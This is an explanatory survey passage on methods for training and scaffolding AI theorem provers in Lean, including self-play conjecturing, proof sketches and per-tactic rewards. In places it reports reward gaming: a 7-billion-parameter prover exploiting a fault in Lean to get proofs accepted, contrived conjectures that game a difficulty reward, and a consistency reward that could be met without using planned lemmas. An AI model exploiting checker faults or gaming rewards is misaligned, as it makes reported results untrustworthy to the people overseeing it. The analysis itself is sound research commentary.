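In each round, the conjecturer writes one lemma or related theorem for each unsolved target, which should be simpler than the target and help prove it. The prover makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement, and Lean checks each attempt. The prover and conjecturer then train as separate models, while the guide stays fixed. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter prover. This model had lost much of its ability to follow general instructions, so Bailey and colleagues first trained the guide on 2,048 correctly formatted ratings from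 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

The conjecturer's reward is the product of a difficulty term and the guide's score:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

If the pass rate is s, the difficulty term is 1 − s. It drops to zero if no attempt succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\bigl(0,\; r+(2-c)+(1-d)\bigr),$$

where r is relevance to the target, from 0 to 5, and c is the complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4. The value of d is 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero. The highest possible score is therefore 8.

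Suppose the target is Schur's inequality, which holds for all non-negative numbers a, b and c:

$$a(a-b)(a-c)+b(b-a)(b-c)+c(c-a)(c-b)\ge 0.$$

A natural conjecture is the same inequality with the added assumption that a ≥ b ≥ c. The assumption fixes the sign of every difference, which makes the proof easier, and the general case follows by relabelling the variables. A contrived conjecture might add the pointless assumption a + 1 > 0 and conclude that a + b ≤ c, or a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ 3abc, or c² = a + 5. This conjecture is true because the middle claim always holds. The ratings and pass rates below are invented for illustration.

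| | Natural conjecture | Contrived conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs in 8 attempts | 2 | 1 |
| Difficulty term | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 |
| Relevance (r) | 5 | 2 |
| Complexity (c) | 0 | 3 |
| Unnecessary assumptions (d) | 0 | 1 |
| Guide's score | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 0, because c is at least 3 |
| Reward | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 0.875 × 0 = 0 |

The contrived conjecture would earn more if the reward depended only on difficulty. The reward multiplies the difficulty score by the guide's score, so high difficulty cannot make up for a zero from the guide. The conjecturer trains on these rewards after they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each round.

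Bailey and colleagues give a similar example from training, in which the target is a problem about side lengths that requires a proof by cases. By round 195, the SGS conjecturer produced a related problem that assumed an ordering of the sides. The conjecturer trained without the guide produced a convoluted set of alternatives from the same target.

### What SGS achieved

The targets came from the autoformalized problems that Lin and colleagues assembled for Goedel-Prover. Bailey and colleagues removed problems that two existing provers solved easily, and any whose negation either prover could prove. They then drew 5,000 at random and discarded those that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323. Some false or badly translated statements probably remain, since a language model made the last selection.

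After 200 rounds and about 6.3 million sampled outputs, SGS had solved more of these targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, solved at pass@4. The comparison is useful but uneven. The larger model had four attempts at each problem, about 13,300 in all, and had not been trained on them, while the smaller one made hundreds of times as many attempts and learned from its successes.

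A closer comparison is with reinforcement learning on the targets alone, using the same base model and the same rule for training the prover. To estimate where each method would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved after C sampled outputs:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the *asymptote*, the share the curve approaches as C grows without limit. The prover has made half of its eventual gain at C = C_mid. B controls how sharply the curve rises. The fitted asymptote for SGS is 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the asymptote for reinforcement learning alone. SGS passed the estimated asymptote for reinforcement learning alone in fewer than 80 rounds.

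To test the fit, they repeated it 100 times on random halves of the data. The asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1%, far smaller than the 7% advantage. However, this procedure measures only the uncertainty in fitting a curve to one training run, not how much the result would vary if they trained the models again.

The ablations, in which Bailey and colleagues removed or froze parts of SGS, suggest that aiming at targets matters more than the guide:

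| Version | Result on the 3,323 targets | What happened to the conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Asymptote of 67.1% | Length and use of "or" stayed close to the targets' |
| No guide | Asymptote of 65.5% | Over 80% had "or" conclusions |
| Conjecturer not trained | Worse than without the guide, better than the baseline | The prover soon mastered them |
| No target shown and no guide | No better than the baseline | Many were suitably hard, but they did not help |

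Removing the guide lowered the asymptote by 1.6 percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, so the guide probably helps, but most of the advantage over the baseline remained without it. The effect of showing the target is harder to isolate, because the version without targets also had no guide.

SGS also overtook STP on these problems after about a million sampled outputs. SGS eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline failed to solve in 4 million outputs. SGS had about 8 million outputs, though, and the baseline's score on these targets is necessarily zero because they were chosen from its failures.

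In the rounds before the prover solved a target, it trained more often on the conjectures written for that target. We would expect this if the conjectures were useful stepping stones. But the prover could equally have been improving in that area of mathematics for other reasons, and so become able to prove both the target and the simpler conjectures related to it.

All of these results are on problems from the training list, and Bailey and colleagues report no scores on miniF2F, PutnamBench or any other held-out set. The solved targets still count as successes, because the prover had no proofs of them to copy and Lean checked each proof it produced. But the experiment doesn't show whether SGS makes the prover better in general or only on these 3,323 problems.

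Experiments outside formal mathematics suggest that the guide could also filter which conjectures the prover trains on. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports tests of self-play on predicting the output of programs in Python and in a small artificial language. A strict filter on which generated tasks entered training kept the process stable under every reward tested, and none of those rewards kept it stable without the filter. Lean already filters out incorrect proofs, but SGS uses the guide only to reward the conjecturer, so the prover can still train on a conjecture that the guide has scored zero. None of the SGS ablations excludes such conjectures from the prover's training.

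### Theorems as a network

Chen and Li describe a network that links theorems if any given prover has similar pass rates on them. Their conjecturer moves at random along these links. Their proof that the number of provable theorems can grow exponentially relies on a three-step cycle.

First, the prover trains on theorems with known proofs and reaches a pass rate of at least p on all but a small fraction ε of them. The conjecturer then moves from each theorem to a neighbour. The prover's pass rates on a theorem and its neighbour differ by at most p/2, so its pass rate is at least p/2 on nearly all the new theorems. If p is 1/2, sixteen attempts at such a theorem have about a 99% chance of finding a proof. The proofs the prover finds become the next training set.

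For the set to keep growing, the walk must continue to reach new theorems, which is the purpose of the connectivity condition. With the constant κ from that condition, the guaranteed minimum number of provable theorems grows in each round by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^2,$$

provided that ε is less than 1/(2κ²). An endlessly branching network in which every theorem has four neighbours and no path loops back satisfies the condition with κ = 2. If training fails on 5% of theorems, the guaranteed minimum then grows by about 18% per round.

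A square grid also gives every theorem four neighbours, but it fails the condition. In an n × n block, the theorems' link counts add up to 4n², and 4n links leave the block. That proportion is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the block grows. A family of theorems that differ only in two whole numbers could form such a grid. If the family has few links to the rest of mathematics, a random conjecturer could spend a very long time producing variations on it.

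Chen and Li illustrate linked theorems with the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent a for which gᵃ equals a given element of a group. Multiplying that element by g raises the answer by one, so a prover that can solve one case can easily solve the next. The cases form a single loop, so repeating this step eventually reaches all of them, but in the enormous groups used in cryptography, reaching most cases this way would take far too long.

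Chen and Li also consider networks made of tightly linked clusters with few connections between them, and propose a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading in different directions. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems, and each theorem has one link to each of four other clusters. A random walk has about a 0.4% chance of leaving its current cluster at each step. In the special class of networks they analyse, the improved conjecturer would have a roughly 80% chance. It would need information about how the network is arranged around each theorem, or a learned approximation.

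Real theorem spaces are unlikely to satisfy all of these assumptions. Two statements that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem has an elementary proof for exponent 4, but the general theorem took more than three centuries to prove. Chen and Li can leave out links between such theorems, but every omitted link makes the connectivity condition harder to meet. They also assume that the conjecturer can list a theorem's neighbours, but which theorems count as neighbours depends on how every possible prover would perform, so in practice a language model has to guess. Training must also succeed on whatever theorems the walk reaches, and a model of fixed size may not be able to keep that up indefinitely.

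Errors also accumulate. In the worst case, the number of starting theorems needed to obtain one example in round t grows as (1/(1 − ε))ᵗ, where ε is the failure rate. At a 5% failure rate, that number grows more than 28,000-fold over 200 rounds. The theorem shows that unlimited growth is possible in a suitable network, but the plateaus in actual training suggest that at least one of its assumptions fails there.

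### AlphaProof's training on a single problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof aims its training even more narrowly than SGS, by building a separate curriculum around one difficult problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover that combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search over Lean tactics. In its main training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove some 80 million formal statements. These came from a language model's translations of about 1 million problems, not from a conjecturer. Even mistranslated statements were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

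If ordinary search fails on a problem, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*. A language model can generate millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trains on these variants while continuing to attempt the original. Proving an easier variant can teach the network a technique that is also needed to prove the original.

Hubert and colleagues tested this on miniF2F, past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the PutnamBench problems from even-numbered years since 1990, which they had kept out of training. They measured computation in TPU-days, each a day's use of one of Google's specialised processors.

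| Method | Average computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Unlike the SGS results, these scores are for problems outside the main training data, though the last two rows include training on variants of the test problems. They show that AlphaProof can solve more problems with more computation, but not how much of the gain comes from the variants, because the last row used a thousand times as much computation as the longest search. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems. At the same rate per tenfold increase,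 another thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points, compared with the 14.6 added by training on variants. The gains from search may well shrink before that point, in which case the variants contributed more than this calculation implies.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants of each. One of the three was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. Human experts had translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

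Both problems AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics. On past IMO problems, after full training on variants, it solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Generating millions of variants therefore does not help equally in every subject.

Kripner and Straka estimate the total computation at about 302,000 TPU-days, or more than 800 years on a single processor. This includes 100,000 TPU-days for translating the problems, 80,000 for the main training, and about 122,000 for training on variants of the 244 miniF2F test problems. Training on variants was a poor use of computation on such an easy benchmark, since two minutes of search per problem had already solved all but about nine. Later systems are also far cheaper on harder problems. Leanstral 1.5, for example, needed about $4 per problem on PutnamBench.

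AlphaProof's variant generator does not learn from the prover's results, yet AlphaProof was still finding new solutions at 500 TPU-days per problem. In the SGS ablation, by contrast, an untrained conjecturer soon ran out of useful problems. A stronger language model that produces millions of variants for each target probably takes much longer to run out than a 7-billion-parameter model that writes one per round.

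### Whether anything bounds self-play

Bailey and colleagues begin from the idea that, in principle, a self-play system can learn without limit. Formal mathematics gives this some support, since the supply of theorems is infinite and Lean can check a proof that no person has seen. But neither fact ensures that the next conjecture will be useful, and in their experiments most of the conjectures an unguided conjecturer produced were not.

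The fitted formula always levels off at some value of A, so an asymptote of 67.1% does not prove that SGS would stop there. Some of the remaining third may be statements that nobody could prove. A plateau is still the best available forecast for this model and this list. A larger model might go further, as Bailey and colleagues expect, but they tested only one size. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to the use of software tools, reports that weaker models often stopped improving within a few rounds, while stronger ones improved more slowly but for longer.

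The guide also depends on human judgment more than the name "Self-Guided" suggests. To write its rubric, Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the conjectures, identified their flaws and instructed the guide to mark those flaws down. The rubric explicitly penalises "or" conclusions, so the low number of them under SGS shows that the conjecturer followed the rule, but not that the guide can recognise new kinds of bad problem. A conjecturer trained for longer, or in another area of mathematics, might produce hard but useless statements in a different way, and someone would then have to notice and revise the rubric.

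Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed guide is probably not enough for the hardest targets, because which kinds of problem help will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the guide to favour conjectures that the prover solved shortly before solving the corresponding target. When the conjecture is a lemma, a more direct test is to assume it in Lean with `sorry` and check whether the prover can then prove the target.

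## Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A *proof sketch*, a formal outline that states several subgoals, also uses `sorry` to assume them without proof. If Lean accepts the outline, the theorem follows from the subgoals, and a prover can work on each one separately. It can keep the proof of one subgoal even if its attempts at the others fail.

Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, and a prover has a 20% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds only if all five parts are right, and the probability of that is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. If Lean checks the lemmas separately and the prover retries only those that fail, it needs 25 attempts on average, each shorter than an attempt at the whole proof. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that someone has already found the right five lemmas, which is often the hardest part.

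### From an informal proof to a formal one

*Ten Formal Proof Sketches* (Wiedijk) pairs textbook proofs, such as the classical proof that √2 is irrational, with formal outlines that leave out the details. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to write such outlines in Isabelle. First, a person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, then translates the draft into a sketch, with three worked examples in its prompt. Finally, an automated prover tries to fill each gap, first with 11 common tactics and then with Sledgehammer.

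One of their examples is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, for any real number a. The informal proof completes the square, and the sketch turns its main steps into subgoals:

$$\left(a-\tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2=a^2-\tfrac{10}{28}a+\left(\tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2,\qquad 0\le a^2-\tfrac{10}{28}a+\left(\tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2,\qquad 0\le 28a^2-10a+\tfrac{25}{28}.$$

The theorem follows because 25/28 is less than 1. Each step is small enough for the automated prover to handle, which would otherwise have to find the whole argument.

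On its own, the automated prover solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. It solved 39.3% with sketches based on human-written proofs and 38.9% with sketches based on drafts by Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. Some of this increase probably comes from extra attempts, since the full method tried 100 sketches per problem. The ablations are more informative because they used the same limit of 100 Codex outputs. Without an informal draft, the score fell from 39.3% to 34.0%. When Codex had to write complete proofs, leaving no gaps for the automated prover to fill, it fell to 30.3%.

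A flawed draft can still lead to a successful formal proof. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 Minerva drafts that had done so and found that 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained a clear error, and five merely restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the automated prover found a proof largely without using the draft. In the other eight, Codex skipped or corrected the faulty steps while writing the sketch.

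### Turning subgoals into training data

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* leaves its models unchanged. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) also used sketches to produce training data. They gave each problem to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that could plan a proof but struggled to write a complete one in Lean. It analysed the problem in ordinary language, then wrote a sketch with `sorry` in place of each subgoal's proof.

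Ren and colleagues then turned each subgoal into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as assumptions. A prover working on the third subgoal could use the first two, even if it hadn't proved them yet. They gave these theorems to a 7-billion-parameter prover, which needed much less compute than DeepSeek-V3. Once it had proved every subgoal, they could combine the proofs into a proof of the original theorem.

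They trained on the results in three ways. One was to add the subgoals to the statements used for expert iteration, both with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions. These statements serve the same purpose as the conjectures in SGS, but they come from a plan for proving the target and don't require a trained conjecturer.

The second use was to teach the model to connect a plan with a proof. Ren and colleagues selected problems that the small prover could not solve as a whole, even though it had proved all of their subgoals. For each one, they joined DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning to the completed Lean proof. They then fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on these few hundred examples and on proofs from expert iteration.

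The model then went through reinforcement learning, making 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per round, with an outcome reward as the main signal. Its proofs often departed from the lemmas in its own plan, so early in training Ren and colleagues added a *consistency reward*, which penalised proofs whose structure did not match the plan and required every planned `have` lemma to appear in the proof. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps.

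The main text describes the consistency reward in words, without a formula for the penalty. It does not compare training with and without the reward, so the size of the benefit is unknown. As described, the rule only checks that a planned lemma is present, so a model could satisfy it by proving the lemma and then reaching the conclusion without using it.

The finished model solved 82.4% of miniF2F at pass@32 and 88.9% at pass@8192. On PutnamBench it solved 49 of 658 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while Goedel-Prover had solved 7 with 512 attempts at each. A 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 others, some of them by exploiting a fault in the version of Lean that checked the proofs.

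### Splitting a subgoal again

If one subgoal remains too hard, the sketch does not yield a proof. In *Hilbert*, Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025) split such subgoals into smaller ones, repeatedly if necessary. They wanted to close the gap between reasoning models and formal provers. Earlier work had found that reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary language, as judged by people, while the best publicly available prover had formally proved only 13%.

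Hilbert combines existing models without training them further. A general-purpose *reasoner*, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans the proof. A specialised prover, such as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, writes Lean proofs, and a search engine finds relevant theorems in Mathlib. Varambally and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the theorem that √10 is irrational. The simplified sketch below is for the same theorem but is not Hilbert's own output.

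```lean
theorem sqrt_ten_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 10) := by
  have h1 : ∀ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 = 10 * b ^ 2 → 2 ∣ a := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 = 10 * b ^ 2 → 2 ∣ b := by sorry
  have h3 : ∀ a b : ℕ, Nat.Coprime a b → a ^ 2 ≠ 10 * b ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h4 : (∀ a b : ℕ, Nat.Coprime a b → a ^ 2 ≠ 10 * b ^ 2) →
      Irrational (Real.sqrt 10) := by sorry
  exact h4 h3
```

If √10 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² would equal 10b². Subgoals `h1` and `h2` say that a and b would both be even, which is impossible because they have no common factor. That contradiction gives `h3`, and `h4` connects this fact about whole numbers to Lean's definition of an irrational number. Hilbert handles such a theorem as follows:

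1. **Direct attempt.** The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If Lean accepts one, Hilbert stops.
2. **Retrieval.** The reasoner writes up to five search queries, and the search engine returns the five closest Mathlib theorems for each. The reasoner selects the ones that look useful. For √10, these might include results about even squares and fractions in lowest terms.
3. **Sketch.** The reasoner writes a detailed informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch. Lean checks the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors.
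4. **Subgoal extraction.** The reasoner rewrites each subgoal as an independent theorem, with whatever assumptions it needs. The theorem for `h3`, for example, would assume `h1` and `h2`. Hilbert counts the `have` lines to make sure that none is missing.
5. **Reassembly.** The reasoner replaces each `sorry` in the sketch with a reference to the matching theorem, and Lean checks everything together. This catches cases where the extracted theorem no longer fits its place in the proof.
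6. **Proving the subgoals.** The prover makes four attempts at each. If they fail, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true. A false one sends Hilbert back to revise the sketch. For a true one, the reasoner tries to write a short proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it. It gives up on a failed proof longer than 30 lines, since the length suggests that the subgoal needs splitting.
7. **Recursion.** Hilbert treats each remaining subgoal as a new theorem and returns to step 2, for up to five levels.

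*Gödel’s Poetry* (2025), developed at the same time, also splits difficult subgoals recursively.

Hilbert used one level of splitting to solve a competition problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B had failed to solve in more than 8,000 attempts. The task is to prove that if n is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer, then n = 42. Hilbert's subgoals are to write the sum as (41n + 42)/(42n), show that 42n divides 41n + 42, and show that the quotient must be 1. Then 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42.

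Hilbert solved 99.2% of miniF2F using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Varambally and colleagues compare this with the 74.6% that the prover solved alone at pass@4, a gain of 24.6 percentage points. But the prover reached 92.2% with 8,192 direct attempts, which reduces the gain to 7 points.

The difference on PutnamBench was larger. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems (70.0%). The prover alone had solved 86 of 644 (13.4%), with 184 attempts at each and a chance to correct its errors. Hilbert's score came from repeated runs whose total computation Varambally and colleagues did not track. With only one run per problem, Hilbert solved 55.9%.

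Hilbert's results depended heavily on how well the reasoner could split theorems. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini, Hilbert solved 88 PutnamBench problems, about the same share as the prover alone. In 87% of the failures, gpt-oss-120b had not produced a usable sketch.

### Rewarding subgoals and keeping lemmas

Hilbert plans all the subgoals at one level before proving them. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, let the model add subgoals as the proof develops. The goals form a stack: a new lemma goes on top, the model works on the top goal, and proving that goal removes it. Their objective is to maximise the expected value of

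$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[R(s_t,g_0)+\lambda R(s_t,g_t)\right],$$

where s_t is the partial proof after t steps, g₀ is the original theorem and g_t is the goal on top of the stack. R is 1 if the proof solves the goal and 0 otherwise. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can make later successes count for less, and λ sets the weight given to subgoals. If λ were 0, there would be no reward until the model had proved the whole theorem.

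Zimmer and colleagues use this reward to guide a tree search, not to train the model. The search favours branches in which Lean has verified more of the model's lemmas. But a verified lemma may be trivial. In one of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs, a subgoal states that cos(2π/7) equals itself. Rewarding each solved subgoal could lead the search to favour branches with such lemmas, although Lean would still reject a final proof that does not prove the theorem.

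Bourbaki solved 26 PutnamBench problems by combining two 7-billion-parameter provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-7B. Kimina-7B alone had solved 10. Ren and colleagues had reported 23 for the DeepSeek model when it wrote proofs without a plan, although that count includes proofs that relied on the fault in Lean. Combining two different models and adding a tree search could each have raised Bourbaki's score, so these totals don't isolate the effect of the subgoal reward.

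Most systems that split theorems discard their lemmas when they move on to the next problem. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a library of lemmas designed to help with new problems. It alternates between two phases. In the *wake* phase, it works on a set of training theorems, splits the hard ones and collects the intermediate results. In the *sleep* phase, it groups similar results and asks a language model for more general lemmas that would help prove each group. It then removes near-duplicates and rarely used lemmas, and keeps new ones only if it can prove them in Lean. The library stays below 100 lemmas, and the models' weights do not change.

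Zhang and colleagues built separate libraries for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, each from 100 training problems. They tested DreamProver on six sets of new problems in these areas. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, it solved 181 of 303 problems, while Hilbert solved 136. They also report that DreamProver's proofs were about half as long and that it used about half as many tokens.

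To control costs, they limited Hilbert to two levels of splitting, whereas Varambally and colleagues had allowed five. This may have lowered its score. On two of the inequality sets, the limited Hilbert solved 44 of 62 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 48 by writing whole proofs, with 32 attempts per problem, and DreamProver solved 53.

There is also reason for caution about lemma libraries in general. Zhang and colleagues cite a later analysis of LEGO-Prover, an earlier system with a growing library. The analysis found no clear evidence that LEGO-Prover reused lemmas effectively or performed better with a fixed amount of computation. DreamProver is tested on separate problems, which is a better check on whether lemmas transfer to new theorems. But the 45-problem difference in total score is between two complete systems, so the library may not account for all of it.

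### How a sketch can fail

Lean treats every `sorry` as a proof, so it accepts a sketch with a false subgoal. In the √10 example, suppose `h3` and `h4` omit the condition `Nat.Coprime a b`. Then `h3` is false, because a = b = 0 satisfies a² = 10b². Lean still accepts the sketch, and the prover could use its entire budget trying to prove `h3`.

Varambally and colleagues found that false subgoals often lacked an assumption or misused natural-number arithmetic. In Lean's natural numbers, 1 divided by 3 and 2 minus 3 both equal 0. Hilbert prompts the reasoner to look for such errors, but the reasoner can be wrong. Proving a subgoal's negation in Lean would confirm that the subgoal is false, but Hilbert's procedure does not include this step.

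A true subgoal can be almost as hard as the theorem. Ren and colleagues give a sketch for a 1992 IMO problem about integers 1 < p < q < r. The problem is to show that if (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is either (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The sketch has four subgoals: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the theorem's own conclusion. The first three follow easily from the ordering, so almost all the difficulty remains in the fourth.

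The useful step is to show that the quotient can only be 1, 2 or 3, and then treat each case separately. The model does this in its informal reasoning and its full proof, but not in the sketch. The full proof contains all four planned lemmas, so it meets the consistency requirement even though the plan divided very little of the work.

Other sketches consist of true and simpler claims but leave gaps that the prover cannot fill. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* solved a problem from the 1959 IMO with a Minerva draft but not with the human-written one. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the human proof left steps too large for the automated prover. In Hilbert's PutnamBench run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 130 of 290 failures occurred while the reasoner was trying to prove a subgoal, after the sketch had passed Lean's check. Another 81 occurred during reassembly and 79 during sketch generation. Each failure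 is counted under the last stage reached, so a poor plan may have caused some of the later failures.

Splitting difficult subgoals again can use up the budget. Hilbert tries up to four sketches for each theorem. If every sketch left two subgoals that needed further splitting, there could be 8 such subgoals at the second level and 8⁴ = 4,096 at the fifth. In practice, the number of model calls varied greatly between problems. Among the PutnamBench problems that Hilbert solved with Gemini, the median was 817 and the average was 5,352.

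### Better training or more search

Of these systems, only DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses subgoals to train a model. The others change how a system allocates computation to a problem, or which models and lemmas it can use. The following comparisons give some idea of how much the structure itself contributes.

| Comparison | Scores | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, with and without informal drafts | 39.3% and 34.0% on miniF2F | Same limit on Codex outputs |
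| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, with written reasoning (32 attempts) and without it (8,192) | 82.4% and 78.3% on miniF2F | The two modes had different training |
| Hilbert and its prover alone (8,192 attempts) | 99.2% and 92.2% on miniF2F | Hilbert adds Gemini, retrieval and error correction |
| Hilbert with repeated runs and with one run | 70.0% and 55.9% on PutnamBench | Same method with different amounts of search |
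| Hilbert with two levels of splitting and with none | 98.4% and 75% on miniF2F | The version with splitting uses more computation and adds Gemini |

The DeepSeek comparison makes it unlikely that extra sampling explains the whole gain. The model used about 6,750 tokens per attempt with written reasoning and 760 without it. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning therefore used about 216,000 tokens per problem, while 8,192 attempts without it used about 6.2 million. The model scored higher with reasoning despite using roughly one twenty-ninth as many tokens.

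This still does not isolate the effect of training on lemmas. The written reasoning includes calculations and corrections as well as a plan, and Ren and colleagues trained the reasoning mode on its own examples and with a further round of reinforcement learning. Their main results do not include a model trained without the subgoal statements, the combined proofs or the consistency reward. The gain could come from any of these, or from general practice at reasoning before writing Lean.

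The number of calls alone also doesn't seem to explain Hilbert's results. Varambally and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 49.1% of miniF2F with 16,384 direct attempts. Delta Prover, which uses the same model to split problems and revise proofs, solved 95.9% with the same number of calls. Hilbert needed at most 11,300 calls to its reasoner and prover combined. This is good evidence that organising the calls helps, but all of these methods combine splitting with feedback from Lean, and writing a short lemma may take much less compute per call than writing a whole proof. Varambally and colleagues did test retrieval separately, and it contributed little to the final score. Without it, Hilbert still solved 97.9% of miniF2F, though it made over 50% more calls to the reasoner.

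A direct test of training on structure would compare two copies of the same prover. One would train on subgoals from proof sketches, and the other on an equal number of similarly difficult statements from another source, such as STP's conjectures. Both would then write whole proofs of new theorems with the same token budget and no outside planner.

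## Rewarding individual proof steps

Even when a proof is divided into lemmas, an outcome reward gives no credit for partial success. A proof with nineteen correct tactics and a mistake in the twentieth scores 0, the same as a nonsensical one. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) describe this in *FormalRewardBench* as a problem of *credit assignment*, working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward. Common forms of reinforcement learning apply a single reward to the whole attempt, so training also encourages the useless steps of a successful proof and discourages the correct steps of a failed one.

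Besides accepting or rejecting a proof, Lean gives the position of each error and can list the goals before and after every tactic. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes such a record for a proof that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down three units gives y = −3x + 2. The record shows how `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring` each changed the goal, and ends with "no goals". When a proof fails, the same kind of record shows which tactic failed first. Lean accepted every tactic before that one, so each was a legal step, though not necessarily a useful one.

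### Scoring each tactic

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns this record into a process reward. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all those after it score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score because they continue from an invalid step.

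The model makes four attempts at each theorem. Let r be the outcome of one attempt (1 or 0), r̄ the average outcome of the four, σ their standard deviation, and s the score of a tactic. The *advantage* A of a token determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}+\begin{cases}s-\bar r & \text{for the first token of a tactic}\\ 0 & \text{for any other token}\end{cases}$$

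The first term is the usual outcome signal. The second applies only to the first token of a tactic, which is normally part of the tactic's name, such as `rw` or `have`.

Here is a five-tactic attempt to prove that if x = y + 1, then x² − 2y is positive. It fails at the fourth tactic.

```lean
theorem five_steps : ∀ x y : ℝ, x = y + 1 → 0 < x ^ 2 - 2 * y := by
  intro x
  intro y
  intro h
  rw [← h]
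  nlinarith [sq_nonneg y]
```

The first three tactics name the variables and the assumption. The fourth tries to replace y + 1 with x, but y + 1 does not occur in the goal, so Lean reports an error. Without the arrow, `rw [h]` would have replaced x with y + 1, and the last line would have finished the proof, because (y + 1)² − 2y equals y² + 1.

Suppose only one of the other three attempts succeeds. Then r̄ is 0.25, and σ is 0.5 if calculated as a sample standard deviation. The outcome term for this proof is (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5.

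| Tactic | Lean's response | Score (s) | s − r̄ | Advantage of its first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intro x` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| `intro y` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| `intro h` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| `rw [← h]` | Error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| `nlinarith [sq_nonneg y]` | Follows an error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.85 |

In the successful attempt, the first token of each tactic has an advantage of 2.25 and the rest have 1.5. All other tokens have an advantage of −0.5.

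The method therefore gives no positive credit for a correct beginning. It penalises the valid steps of a failed proof almost as heavily as the mistake, and it also penalises the last line, which was correct. The mistake here is the arrow, but the tactic score falls on the first token, `rw`, which also begins the correct line. Even so, this placement worked better in Kim and Yun's tests than spreading the score over the whole tactic or putting it on the last token.

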